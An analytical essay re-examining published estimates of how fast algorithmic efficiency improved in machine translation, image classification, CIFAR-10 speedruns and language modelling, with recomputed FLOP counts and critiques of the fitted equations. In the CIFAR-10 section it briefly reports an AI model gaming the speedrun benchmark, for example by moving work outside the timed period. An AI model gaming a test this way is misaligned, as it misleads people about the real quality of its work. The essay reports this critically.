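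Both papers describe their networks in enough detail to count the arithmetic directly, which removes the need to guess how busy the GPUs were. Each of seq2seq's LSTMs uses 32 million parameters per word, and the decoder uses another 80 million to choose each French word. The training text contained 304 million English and 348 million French words, and the system went through it 7.5 times. With 2 operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the usual factor of 3 for the forward and backward passes, one model took

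$$\big(304 \times 32 + 348 \times 112\big) \times 10^{12} \times 2 \times 3 \times 7.5 \approx 2.2 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

and five took $1.1 \times 10^{19}$. For each pair of English and French tokens, the base Transformer uses about 60 million parameters: 19 million in the encoder, 25 million in the decoder and 16 million to choose the output. It trained for 100,000 steps on about 25,000 tokens in each language, which comes to

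$$(2.5 \times 10^{9}) \times (60 \times 10^{6}) \times 2 \times 3 \approx 9 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

Twenty percent of that is $1.8 \times 10^{17}$, and the efficiency factor is again about 60. Both original estimates seem to be too high by a factor of about 3.6, and the errors cancel. (OpenAI also attempted a direct count for seq2seq, but it appears to have included the parameters of the word tables, which a system only looks up and doesn't multiply. The factors it prints also give about 11,100 petaFLOP when multiplied together, not the 7,300 shown.)

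The direct count also breaks the 61x saving into three factors. One Transformer replaces an ensemble of five seq2seq models, which gives a factor of 5. It needs about a fifth as much text as each seq2seq model processed, which gives another 5. The remaining 2.4 comes from doing less arithmetic per word, mostly because the vocabulary is smaller. Without the parameters that choose the output word, seq2seq uses 64 million parameters per pair of words and the Transformer 44 million, a ratio of only 1.5. The first factor of 5 depends on accepting the ensemble as the best that a developer could have done in 2014.

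Seq2seq was a first demonstration that a purely neural system could compete, and it still had easy improvements left. Sutskever and colleagues call it "relatively unoptimized", and it lost points whenever the reference translation contained a word outside its vocabulary. Wu and colleagues list a similar six-layer LSTM system whose score rose from 31.5 to 33.1 BLEU with a method for copying rare words from the source sentence. Older statistical systems, which translate by combining memorised phrases, had reached 37.0 BLEU on the same test by 2014.

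Seq2seq also had less training data, a selected subset of 12 million sentence pairs, while the Transformer had all 36 million. By the 20% mark, the Transformer had processed about 500 million French tokens, roughly half of one pass through its data, so few sentences had been repeated. Seq2seq needed more than seven passes through its data. A network usually learns more from new sentences than from repeated ones, so some of the saving in text may come from the larger dataset rather than the Transformer's design.

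### The comparison with GNMT

The 9-fold figure avoids several of these problems. GNMT and the big Transformer are both single models, trained on the same 36 million sentence pairs with vocabularies of 32,000 wordpieces, and Vaswani and colleagues used the same formula to calculate the compute of both. The figure also depends less on the learning curve, since comparing complete runs gives 6x, fairly close to 9x. The result is similar for English-to-German translation, where the base Transformer scored 27.3 BLEU, compared with 24.6 for GNMT, and its complete run took one-seventh of the compute.

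However, this figure also leaves out part of GNMT's training. The first stage took about 6 days on 96 GPUs, which gives the $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in the calculation at the 2.8 trillion operations per second that Vaswani and colleagues assume for each GPU. The second stage took about 3 more days, and GNMT only reached 39.92 BLEU after it. If the second stage used the same 96 GPUs, as OpenAI assumes in its GNMT estimate, the total would be $2.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP and the efficiency factor about 13. On the other hand, the second stage used a lot of compute to gain one point of BLEU that human raters didn't notice.

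The compute estimate is also less reliable for GNMT than for seq2seq. Wu and colleagues describe about 2 million training steps of 128 sentence pairs each in the first stage. If that count covers all 12 copies of the model that trained in parallel, GNMT went through its data about seven times. If its sentences were also as long on average as those in seq2seq's training data, the dimensions of its network imply roughly $10^{19}$ FLOP, less than a tenth of the published figure. The same method gives $6.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP for the big Transformer at the 68% mark.

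On this rough count, the two systems did amounts of arithmetic within a factor of two of each other before GNMT's second stage. That stage would have added a good deal more, since it generated 15 sample translations for each sentence. The reduction in arithmetic could still be well below 9x, and much of the rest could come from the Transformer's ability to keep GPUs busy, which a FLOP count is meant to exclude.

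The 9-month period makes any rate even less certain. An efficiency factor of 4 would mean a doubling time of 4.5 months, and a factor of 13 would mean 2.4 months, but both describe the single step from recurrence to attention. The GNMT comparison helps check how large that step was, but it isn't a second measurement of how often such steps occur.

### Translation efficiency after 2017

The translation record in OpenAI's tracker ends with the Transformer, because the tracker still lists only the original two systems at each score.

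Later efforts to make translation more efficient mostly measured things other than training compute. WMT, the conference series behind the 2014 test, ran a competition to make translation systems faster and smaller with little loss of quality. Heafield, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Efficient Translation*, report 76 entries from five teams, with systems that could translate hundreds of millions of words for a dollar. But the task concerns the quality of systems and the cost of deploying them, according to its website, *Neural Machine Translation Speed*. Developers often make a small, fast system by training it on the output of a large one, which increases the total training compute. MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite, included training GNMT and the Transformer to a fixed BLEU score, but it recorded how long this took on different machines, so its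 results mainly reflect progress in hardware and software.

No later series appears to track the training compute needed to reach a fixed translation score, although individual results that would extend the record may well exist. Such a series would also be harder to interpret now, because by 2025 and 2026 people were using general language models for much of the work that dedicated translation systems used to do. These models learn to translate along with many other skills, so there is no clear way to say what share of their training compute went into translation. Their scores on the 2014 test would also be suspect, because its sentences and reference translations have been public for years and may be in the training text.

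A researcher could still train a dedicated translation system with current methods and count the FLOP it needs to reach 34.8 or 39.92 BLEU. That would show whether efficiency kept improving after the Transformer or whether the 2017 jump was exceptional.

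## A second estimate for image classification from published models

Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time for image classification describes progress at a single level of accuracy, AlexNet's. Erdil and Besiroglu avoided picking a level by fitting an equation for accuracy to the published results of more than a hundred ImageNet systems. They estimated that algorithmic progress doubled efficiency about every 9 months (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 months), almost twice as fast as the earlier estimate.

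### An equation for accuracy

The equation multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1. One rises with training compute and the other with the number of training images, so a system with too little data can't reach high accuracy however much compute it uses. Both numbers can also change with the calendar year, which stands in for better methods. In symbols,

$$P = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

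$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}(\text{year} - 2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln(\text{compute})$$

$$D = \beta_1 + \beta_{\text{year}}(\text{year} - 2012) + \beta_{\text{data}} \ln(\text{images})$$

$P$ is top-1 accuracy, which counts only the system's best guess. $C$ and $D$ measure effective compute and effective data on logarithmic scales, and $\sigma$ turns each into a number between 0 and 1. (The full version adds random noise.) Compute and images are in multiples of what AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The fitted values are:

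| | Level for AlexNet | Gain per year | Gain per unit of ln(input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, $C$ | 0.889 | 0.159 | 0.154 |
| Effective data, $D$ | 1.783 | 0.019 | 0.063 |

For AlexNet, this gives $\sigma(0.889) \times \sigma(1.783) = 0.709 \times 0.856 \approx 0.61$, close to its actual top-1 accuracy of about 63%.

The rate of algorithmic progress comes from comparing two entries in the first row. A year of better methods adds 0.159 to $C$, and multiplying compute by $e$ (about 2.7) adds 0.154. A year is therefore worth $0.159/0.154 \approx 1.03$ natural-log units of compute, which is the same as multiplying compute by $e^{1.03} \approx 2.8$. The doubling time is

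$$T = 12 \times \ln 2 \times \frac{0.154}{0.159} \approx 8.1 \text{ months}$$

The published figure is 8.95 months because Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many randomly resampled versions of their dataset and averaged the doubling times. A few very long ones presumably raised the average. They also express the rate as about 101% a year. This is the ratio of the two coefficients, in log units, so it corresponds to growth of about 2.7x a year rather than one doubling.

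The interval is extremely wide when compounded over seven years. A doubling time of 25 months gives a 10-fold saving, 9 months gives about 650-fold, and 4 months gives about 2 million-fold. The interval includes both the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found for images and the 6 months they found for translation, so this estimate is not enough to conclude that image classification progressed more slowly. The ends of the interval are also rough. The paper labels its intervals as 95% in some places and 90% in others, and it describes using only 100 resampled datasets, so two or three unusual ones could move either end.

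### Why 9 months and not 16

In *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), their summary of the work, Erdil and Besiroglu point out that 16 months is inside their interval. The two results may therefore differ partly by chance. But they also offer two reasons for expecting a real difference, the main one being that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy threshold. To show how much the threshold matters, they used their fitted equation to calculate how quickly the compute needed for different accuracies had halved:

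| Top-1 accuracy | 60% | 70% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of efficiency (months) | 7.7 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 0.7 |

The paper's claim that threshold-based rates can vary by around a factor of ten comes from this table. Nearly all of the variation is in the last column, because of the equation's form. Since $\sigma(C)$ can't exceed 1, accuracy can't exceed $\sigma(D)$, however much compute a developer uses. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the fitted values put this ceiling at 85.6% in 2012 and 86.7% in 2017. A target just below the ceiling requires an enormous amount of compute, so a slight rise in the ceiling greatly reduces the compute needed. A target of 88% is above the ceiling until about 2023. The factor of ten therefore comes from targets near the limit of what the equation allows, and nobody measured it by training systems.

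At AlexNet's 63% accuracy, the same table implies a doubling time of 7.5 to 7.7 months, so under this equation the low accuracy threshold doesn't explain Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months. Their check at ResNet-50's higher accuracy, which supports a doubling time of 12 to 18 months, doesn't suggest a large threshold effect either.

The threshold argument could still hold for real systems. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) separates two quantities that people often treat as one: how much more compute old methods would need to match new ones, and how much less compute new methods need to match old ones. Hernandez and Brown measured only the second. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation gives almost the same value for both when accuracy is well below the ceiling, because it assumes that a year of progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every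 scale. If newer methods save more compute at high accuracy, an equation fitted mostly to systems better than AlexNet would show faster progress than a test at AlexNet's level.

Their other reason is that retrained copies of old networks benefit from newer code libraries, which makes the old networks look better than they were. But a faster library doesn't change the number of FLOP, and Erdil and Besiroglu say they based their compute estimates on each network's architecture, dataset size and number of epochs. Faster libraries would affect their results only for systems whose compute they inferred from training time.

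They also chose nearly opposite data. Hernandez and Brown relied on retrained copies, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu excluded re-implementations because they found the reported performance unreliable. Their AlexNet is therefore the 2012 original, while later systems include any improvements in training that their developers had made by then. This could make progress look faster. But they also excluded systems that came from architecture search, because they thought these probably scale differently. That removes EfficientNet, the record holder in the OpenAI series, and leaving out an unusually efficient late system would more likely lower the measured rate of progress.

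Errors in the compute estimates could also contribute to the gap. Random errors in an input usually make a regression underestimate that input's effect. Because later systems tend to use more compute, the regression would attribute some of the missing effect to the year, which would make the estimated doubling time too short. The gap could close without a large change in the coefficients. A compute coefficient of 0.20 and a year coefficient of 0.10, both well inside their intervals, would give a doubling time of almost 17 months.

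### Dividing the credit between algorithms, compute and data

Erdil and Besiroglu also used the equation to estimate how much of the improvement between two systems came from each of algorithms, compute and data. The estimate depends on the order of the changes, because a given increase in compute adds less accuracy to a system that is already good. Shapley values, a method from game theory, remove this dependence by averaging over every possible order.

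The fitted equation predicts that a hypothetical 2016 system with ten times AlexNet's compute and the same training images would have an accuracy 14.4 percentage points higher than AlexNet's.

| Order of changes | Gain from four years of algorithms | Gain from 10x compute |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, then compute | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| Compute, then algorithms | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 9.5 | 4.9 |

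Algorithms get 66% of the credit and compute gets 34%. Adding data as a third factor gives six possible orders, but the calculation works the same way.

The published shares for three pairs of real systems are below. ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L are larger models related to ResNet-50. ViT-e is a vision transformer, which applies the Transformer to small patches of an image instead of words.

| Change | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
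|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

(The paper gives the reduction in error from AlexNet to ResNet-50 as 23.7 points. Its own figures for other pairs imply 13.8, so this is probably a misprint.)

Erdil and Besiroglu's overall summary is 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. That roughly fits the pairs from AlexNet to the largest recent systems, but algorithms account for only 25% to 35% in the pairs that start from ResNet-50 or ResNeXt-101.

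The share falls because later systems used so much more compute and data. It doesn't show that algorithmic progress slowed, since the equation assumes a constant yearly rate and couldn't detect a slowdown. Erdil and Besiroglu write that their dataset is too small, and too concentrated in later years, to show whether the rate was constant.

Nearly all of the improvement credited to algorithms comes from using compute better rather than learning more from each image. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, better use of compute accounts for 60 points and better use of data for 5. The fitted yearly gain in effective data is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

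These shares also don't predict what would happen if compute stopped growing. In the LessWrong discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one commenter objected that researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, and that the equation leaves out the compute those experiments use.

### How far to trust the fit

More than half of the systems in the dataset trained on exactly the same images, as one of the paper's authors acknowledges in that discussion, so the dataset provides little evidence about the effect of more data. To get stable results, Erdil and Besiroglu used priors that pull each coefficient towards zero unless the data support another value. Without priors, about 5% of the resampled datasets gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. Even with priors, very different sets of coefficients sometimes fitted almost equally well. Depending on the version of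 the equation, 2% to 5% of the refits produced one of these alternatives.

The results also depend on the choice of equation, which treats algorithms and compute as substitutes, so enough of one can always make up for a lack of the other. The author says in the discussion that this is an assumption rather than a finding, and that it is probably least accurate for unusual combinations, such as a very old method with a huge amount of compute. The equation also allows accuracy to reach 100%, although the author estimates that 1% to 2% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. He thinks the fit is usable for describing the past decade, but wouldn't trust it outside the range of the data.

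Both estimates may include some progress that applies only to ImageNet. Researchers can adjust their ideas based on ImageNet scores, and some of the resulting gains don't carry over to other images. The author gives the example of training a classifier to resist deliberately altered images, which lowers its accuracy on ImageNet but improves results when developers adapt it to more varied tasks.

Many of these limits also apply to the similar equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to language models.

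### Image-classification efficiency after 2019

Both rates are still in use. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, from March 2026, cites the 16-month figure, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, uses the 9-month figure. Nobody seems to have extended either ImageNet series with the same method, and the later evidence is mostly indirect.

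Some published results suggest rapid progress. *EfficientNetV2* (2021) reports networks that train up to 11 times faster than EfficientNet and more recent competitors. This figure is a best case, and it measures speed, which also depends on how well a design suits the chip. If it were an 11-fold saving in FLOP over EfficientNet, published two years earlier, efficiency would have doubled about every 7 months.

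Other results suggest that changes in architecture have helped less since then. *Which Transformer to Favor* (Nauen, Palacio and colleagues, 2023) compares more than 45 image classifiers trained with one updated recipe, including many whose designers had claimed they were more efficient than the original vision transformer of 2020. On three of the four measures of speed and memory, no other model beat the original on both efficiency and accuracy. The comparison excludes any progress in training methods, because the original also received the updated recipe.

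Gains from changing the rule for updating parameters can also be small. In *NysAct* (2025), ResNet-50 reached 72% top-1 accuracy in 115 epochs with a new rule and 126 with the classic one. The older AdamW rule needed slightly fewer than 115. AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, could provide a more systematic record. According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) and *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), it fixes the network and the target, which is about 77.4% top-1 accuracy for ResNet-50. But it measures time rather than FLOP and deliberately leaves out progress in architecture.

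The longest continuous record is for CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes. Programmers compete to train a network to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single A100, a type of Nvidia GPU. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) lists earlier records equivalent to 10.4 seconds in 2019 and 6.3 seconds in 2023. The record had fallen to 1.98 seconds by 2026, when the organisation Fulcrum had AI models try to beat it. Fulcrum's *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reduced it to 1.83 seconds by starting training on smaller versions of the images. That figure excludes several tricks that improved the measured time without making training more efficient, such as moving work outside the timed period.

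This is a 5.7-fold improvement in about seven years, or a doubling roughly every three years. A doubling time of 16 months would have given an improvement of about 40-fold. The saving in FLOP is probably smaller than 5.7-fold, because some of the gain came from using the GPU better. One such step in Jordan's work cut the time by 14% without changing the arithmetic.

CIFAR-10 therefore continues neither trend, largely because of the starting date. The 2019 record came right after a burst of progress in the DAWNBench contest. Lambda, which sells GPU computing, reports in its post *ResNet9* a gain of more than 16-fold between two successive winners. The earlier winner, which Howard (2018) describes in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, used eight GPUs and the later one used a single GPU, so part of the gain may come from wasting less GPU capacity. Progress since then might also have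 been slow because few people work on the problem, or because there is little left to save in a run that lasts a few seconds.

Jordan's experiments also show why a saving measured on one system may not carry over to another. A better choice of starting parameters cut the training needed by 3 epochs when he added it to a basic version that took 21. Removing it from his final version, which took 9.9 epochs, added 2.9 epochs. The saving was about the same number of epochs in both cases, but it was 14% of the training in one and 23% in the other. Most of the techniques he tested behaved this way, so their savings added up instead of multiplying.

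CIFAR-10 also offers some direct evidence that measured progress depends on the accuracy threshold. Jordan's 2024 methods took 0.36 petaFLOP (a petaFLOP is $10^{15}$ FLOP) to reach 94% accuracy and 7.2 petaFLOP to reach 96%. His code repository, *cifar10-airbench*, later listed 0.29 and 3.1. The compute needed fell by a factor of 1.2 at the lower threshold and 2.3 at the higher one, or about four times as many halvings at the higher threshold. Part of the difference may be because the original 96% method was a simple modification of the 94% one and had more room for improvement.

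## Language modelling from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues studied language models with much the same method that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for image classifiers. From about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, they estimated that better methods doubled training efficiency about every 8 months. That is close to Erdil and Besiroglu's 9 months for images and slower than the 6 months for translation. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post about more recent models, calls Ho and colleagues' paper the canonical one on algorithmic progress and reports its result as about 3x a year.

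### The data and the equation

Ho and colleagues gathered results for roughly 400 models from published papers and tested 25 models themselves. They could use a model only if they knew its perplexity on WikiText or the Penn Treebank, its publication date, its number of parameters and the size of its training dataset. They included at most three models per paper, because models from the same paper tend to resemble each other. They also left out models that came from architecture search, compression or distillation (training a model on the output of another), since these probably scale differently.

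Their starting point is a scaling law that researchers at the AI company DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and dataset become, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from the limited data.

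To include algorithmic progress, they let effective parameters and effective data grow exponentially with $t$, the number of years from a reference date to the model's publication, even if $N$ and $D$ stay the same. They also dropped $E$, which they couldn't estimate well. The result is

$$L = A\,N^{-\alpha}\, e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}\,t} + B\,D^{-\beta}\, e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}\,t}$$

$A$ and $B$ take different values for each test collection, but the other four coefficients are the same for all of them.

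Ho and colleagues chose this equation from about 90 versions by fitting each one to all but one of the models, predicting the loss of the omitted model, and repeating this for every model. The chosen version explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Versions in which the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could differ or change over time explained 88% to 91%, so the data aren't enough to determine whether a year of progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale, as the chosen equation assumes, or whether the gains depend on scale.

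### From the coefficients to a doubling time

Effective data doubles when $e^{(\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta)T} = 2$, so its doubling time is $T_D = (\beta/\beta_{\text{year}}) \ln 2$. The formula for parameters has the same form. The preprint from March 2024 gives these values, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Gain per year | Exponent | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.004 (−0.058 to 0.032) | 0.068 (0.045 to 0.127) | 11.8 years |
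| Data | 0.036 (−0.002 to 0.080) | 0.040 (0.023 to 0.062) | 0.77 years |

Training compute is about $6ND$, by the same counting as for the translation systems, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up:

$$T_C = \left(\frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}\right)^{-1} = \left(\frac{1}{11.8} + \frac{1}{0.77}\right)^{-1} \approx 0.72 \text{ years} \approx 8.7 \text{ months}$$

The published figure is 8.4 months, the median over 100 resampled datasets.

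Neither of the yearly gains is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the combined rate is. This is because the fit uses only the total loss, so either term can account for any fall over time that larger models and datasets don't explain. In the resampled datasets, a high value for one yearly gain usually came with a low or negative value for the other.

If the two yearly gains swapped places, so that parameters gained 0.036 a year and data 0.004, the loss would fall just as fast as before, provided both error terms were the same size. The doubling time would drop from 11.8 years to 1.3 for parameters and rise from 0.77 years to 6.9 for data. Each would change ninefold, but the combined doubling time would only rise from 8.7 months to 13.2.

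The split between parameters and data is weak evidence about where progress came from. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gains from data to parameters, while the combined rate of progress was much more stable.

The combined rate still depends on small differences in loss. With these coefficients, doubling compute and dividing it optimally between parameters and data lowers the loss by about 1.7%, while a year of better methods lowers it by about 2.4%. The doubling time in years is the first number divided by the second, so anything that changes the loss by a percent or two a year could change the estimate substantially.

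### How uncertain the estimate is

Ho and colleagues published a revised version at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024. They had rechecked the data, corrected errors, and changed how they combined the results of different equations.

| Doubling time in months | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation, median | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Preferred equation, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
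| Several equations combined, median | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Several equations combined, 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |
| Headline in the abstract | 8 (95% interval: 5 to 14) | 8 (90% interval: 2 to 22) |

The two headline intervals differ in their confidence level and in the uncertainty they include. The preprint's 5 to 14 months covers only the preferred equation, whereas 2 to 22 months also includes the disagreement between equations. The wider interval is a fairer description of the data, since several equations fitted about equally well. The appendix makes clear that it is a 90% interval, although one passage of the revised paper labels it 95%. It is equivalent to about 1.5x to 64x per year, and Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest of these rates.

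The preferred equation's median fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months. The change is well within the margin of error, but it means that the paper's estimate is close to either the 9 months for images or the headline 6 months for translation, depending on the version.

The estimate also depends on how one counts training data. $6ND$ equals the compute used in training only if $D$ counts every token each time the model processes it. In the main analysis, $D$ is the size of the dataset, so the estimate is not strictly a FLOP count like Hernandez and Brown's. Some papers report training for 100 to 1,000 epochs, so the two ways of counting can differ by a factor of 100 or more. When Ho and colleagues counted every token processed, the preprint's median fell to 3.5 months (95% interval 1.4 to 20.9), but that analysis dropped about 90 models whose number of epochs was unknown. Including those models and assuming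 one epoch for each gave 9.1 months. In the revised version, the same assumption gave no statistically significant evidence of progress. Ho and colleagues prefer dataset size because repeating the same text brings diminishing returns, and they suspect that the one-epoch assumption is poor.

The preprint also includes a more direct check, similar to Hernandez and Brown's method. Ho and colleagues took models with about the same performance as a well-known older one and fitted a line to their training compute over time. The doubling time was 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM (Nvidia, 2019), 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and 6.9 months at the level of Gopher (DeepMind, 2021). The revised version drops the last two comparisons and gives 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for a new comparison with ALiBi, a Transformer with a different way of representing word positions.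 Both figures are within the paper's wide interval but longer than its medians.

These checks are too rough to distinguish between 6 and 15 months. Each uses only a few models, and the models don't perform equally well. Those in the Megatron-LM comparison had losses between 2.87 and 3.06, a gap that corresponds to about a 13-fold difference in compute under the coefficients above.

### The Transformer and the break around 2017

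In translation, most of the measured progress came in one jump, with the Transformer. Ho and colleagues tested for a similar break in language modelling by allowing the rate of progress to change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. Progress was faster after the break in every case, but much faster only for 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. They don't consider this strong evidence of an acceleration. The dataset has few models from before 2017, and the test could easily miss a modest change. The test does provide some evidence that progress didn't slow once the Transformer had arrived, because progress was slightly faster after the start of 2018 than before it.

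They also estimated the Transformer's own contribution by adding a factor to the equation that multiplies a Transformer's loss. The dataset contains 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly LSTMs and other recurrent networks. Transformers had a loss 4.6% lower than other models with the same date, parameters and data. If each doubling of compute lowers loss by 1.7%, that is equivalent to about 2.7 doublings, or 6.5x the compute. Their full calculation gives 7.2x for a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP (95% interval 3.3x to 45.7x) and 6.6x at $10^{22}$ FLOP. The revised version raises the 7.2x estimate to 9.6x (90% interval 4.3x to 34.5x).

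A 7.2-fold gain is 2.8 doublings, or about two years of progress at the average rate. It is close to the Transformer's 9-fold saving over GNMT in translation, though the tasks and scores differ. The Transformer's 61-fold saving over seq2seq is outside the interval, but that comparison covers three years of other improvements as well as the five-model ensemble.

The 7.2x estimate depends on context length, the amount of text a model can use for each prediction. Transformers make better use of long contexts than recurrent networks do, so tests with longer contexts would probably show a bigger advantage. Ho and colleagues didn't control for context length. They tried to measure progress without the Transformer by fitting the equation only to other models. The median doubling time was 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, where a negative value means that efficiency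 fell. It is therefore unclear how fast language modelling would have progressed without the Transformer.

The preprint also estimates the gain from the Chinchilla scaling law, which led developers to train on more data relative to the size of their models. It puts the compute saving at 1.75x at the scale of GPT-2 and 4x at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model. Epoch AI's summary of the preprint equates this gain with 8 to 16 months of progress. The revised version lowers the savings to 1.25x and 1.6x, equivalent to less than six months of progress at the same average rate.

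### How much compute contributed

Ho and colleagues use Shapley values to attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and the other 5% to 40% to algorithms. This range comes from comparing different pairs of models, so it isn't a margin of error. Algorithms account for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, 19% from the same 2012 network to GPT-3, and 5% from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-2.

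As with image classification, algorithms' share is smaller for later models because developers increased compute much faster, so the decline isn't evidence that algorithmic progress slowed. The share also can't be used to tell whether methods for language improved faster than methods for images, because at any given rate of algorithmic progress, it is smaller in a field that increases its compute faster.

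### The 22,000-fold extrapolation

Ho and colleagues also write that, between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic progress improved performance as much as about 22,000 times more compute would have. This figure is an extrapolation. It takes a doubling time of about 7.5 months and compounds it over nine years:

$$2^{108/7.5} \approx 22{,}000$$

Because progress compounds, the total improvement is extremely sensitive to the doubling time. The preprint's median of 8.4 months would give about a 7,400-fold improvement, and the revised median of 6.1 months about a 210,000-fold improvement. The ends of the preprint's 95% interval, 14.3 and 4.5 months, would give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold improvements.

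Ho and colleagues state that no comparison in their dataset shows a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. They wouldn't expect to see one, because early researchers didn't train models with huge amounts of compute that later researchers could match using tiny amounts. Still, they accept that the lack of such cases makes the extrapolation less reliable.

They also warn that the figure does not mean modern methods could make a very small model as good as a large old one. Some innovations help little or not at all at small scale, where LSTMs can be more efficient than Transformers. Other innovations may stop helping as models grow.

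The 22,000-fold extrapolation starts in 2014, the year of the earliest model in the dataset with known training compute, but some later work, including that of Gundlach and colleagues, gives the period as 2012 to 2023. Spreading the same gain over eleven years would imply a doubling time of about 9 months. At the original rate, eleven years would give a gain of about 200,000-fold.

Ho and colleagues compare the 22,000-fold gain with the growth in physical compute, which they estimate at about a million-fold. Multiplied together, these give a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. The million-fold estimate is also approximate. They base it on a doubling every 6 months, which over nine years gives only about 260,000-fold, while a chart in the revised version shows 17 million-fold. Depending on the figure used, physical compute accounts for 55% to 63% of the growth in effective compute,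 measured in doublings.

### Data quality, context length and evaluation

The equation includes the number of tokens in a dataset but not their quality. If developers replace poor web text with better text, a model reaches the same loss with fewer tokens, and the fit counts this as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues say their method can't separate better data from better use of data. In his Epoch AI post, Ho argues that most of the measured progress may come from better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name. He notes that the fit attributes most gains to data efficiency, which is consistent with his argument, but he considers this weak evidence because the split is so unstable.

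A related problem is that some training data resembles the test data. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training dataset of fixed size cut a model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change had the same effect as almost four years of progress.

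For the revised version, Ho and colleagues checked which models had trained on text from the benchmark datasets. About 85% had trained on only the training part, 2% on neither part, and 13% on the test part as well. Fitting the equation to only the 85% lowered the median from 6.1 months to 5.7. Training on the test text therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, though this check doesn't address gradual improvements in data quality.

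Longer contexts also lower the loss, because a model given more of the preceding text has more to base its prediction on. From published results on this effect, Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly drop in loss from growing context lengths was 10% to 60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. The equation has no term for context length, so the estimated rate of algorithmic progress probably includes some of this gain. Whether the gain should count as algorithmic progress is partly a matter of definition, since new algorithms made long contexts practical.

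The papers also differ in how they calculated perplexity. Splitting rare words into fragments, as GNMT did, lowered the perplexity of one LSTM by about 30%. In another case, undoing some oddities in how WikiText separates words and punctuation lowered perplexity by about 10%. Ho and colleagues argue that such differences are mostly noise, and that evaluation methods couldn't plausibly have changed enough to lower perplexity by 10% every year. That seems right for the average over a decade, but they acknowledge that a single switch to word fragments could exaggerate progress around the time of OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018. Adding vocabulary size to the equation changed the preprint's median only slightly, to 8.0 months.

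### Selection bias and the reply to it

In the equation, algorithmic quality depends only on the date, so two labs that publish in the same month have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this could bias the result, because labs probably choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

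He shows the problem in a simplified case in which only data limits performance. If $\varepsilon$ is how much better or worse a lab's methods are than the average for that year, then

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta\,(\ln D + \varepsilon) - \beta_{\text{year}}\,t$$

Researchers can't observe $\varepsilon$, so they fit the equation without it. This doesn't bias the estimates if $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to $D$. But if labs with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes to data some of the reduction in loss that came from methods. The estimate of $\beta$ is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress, $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, is too low. Both errors reverse if labs with better methods use less data.

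Either pattern is plausible. The labs with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a lab with better methods might release the leading model without collecting as much data. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and dataset sizes from the original study and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when $\varepsilon$ and $\ln D$ had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He cautions that these numbers depend heavily on how much he assumed labs differ.

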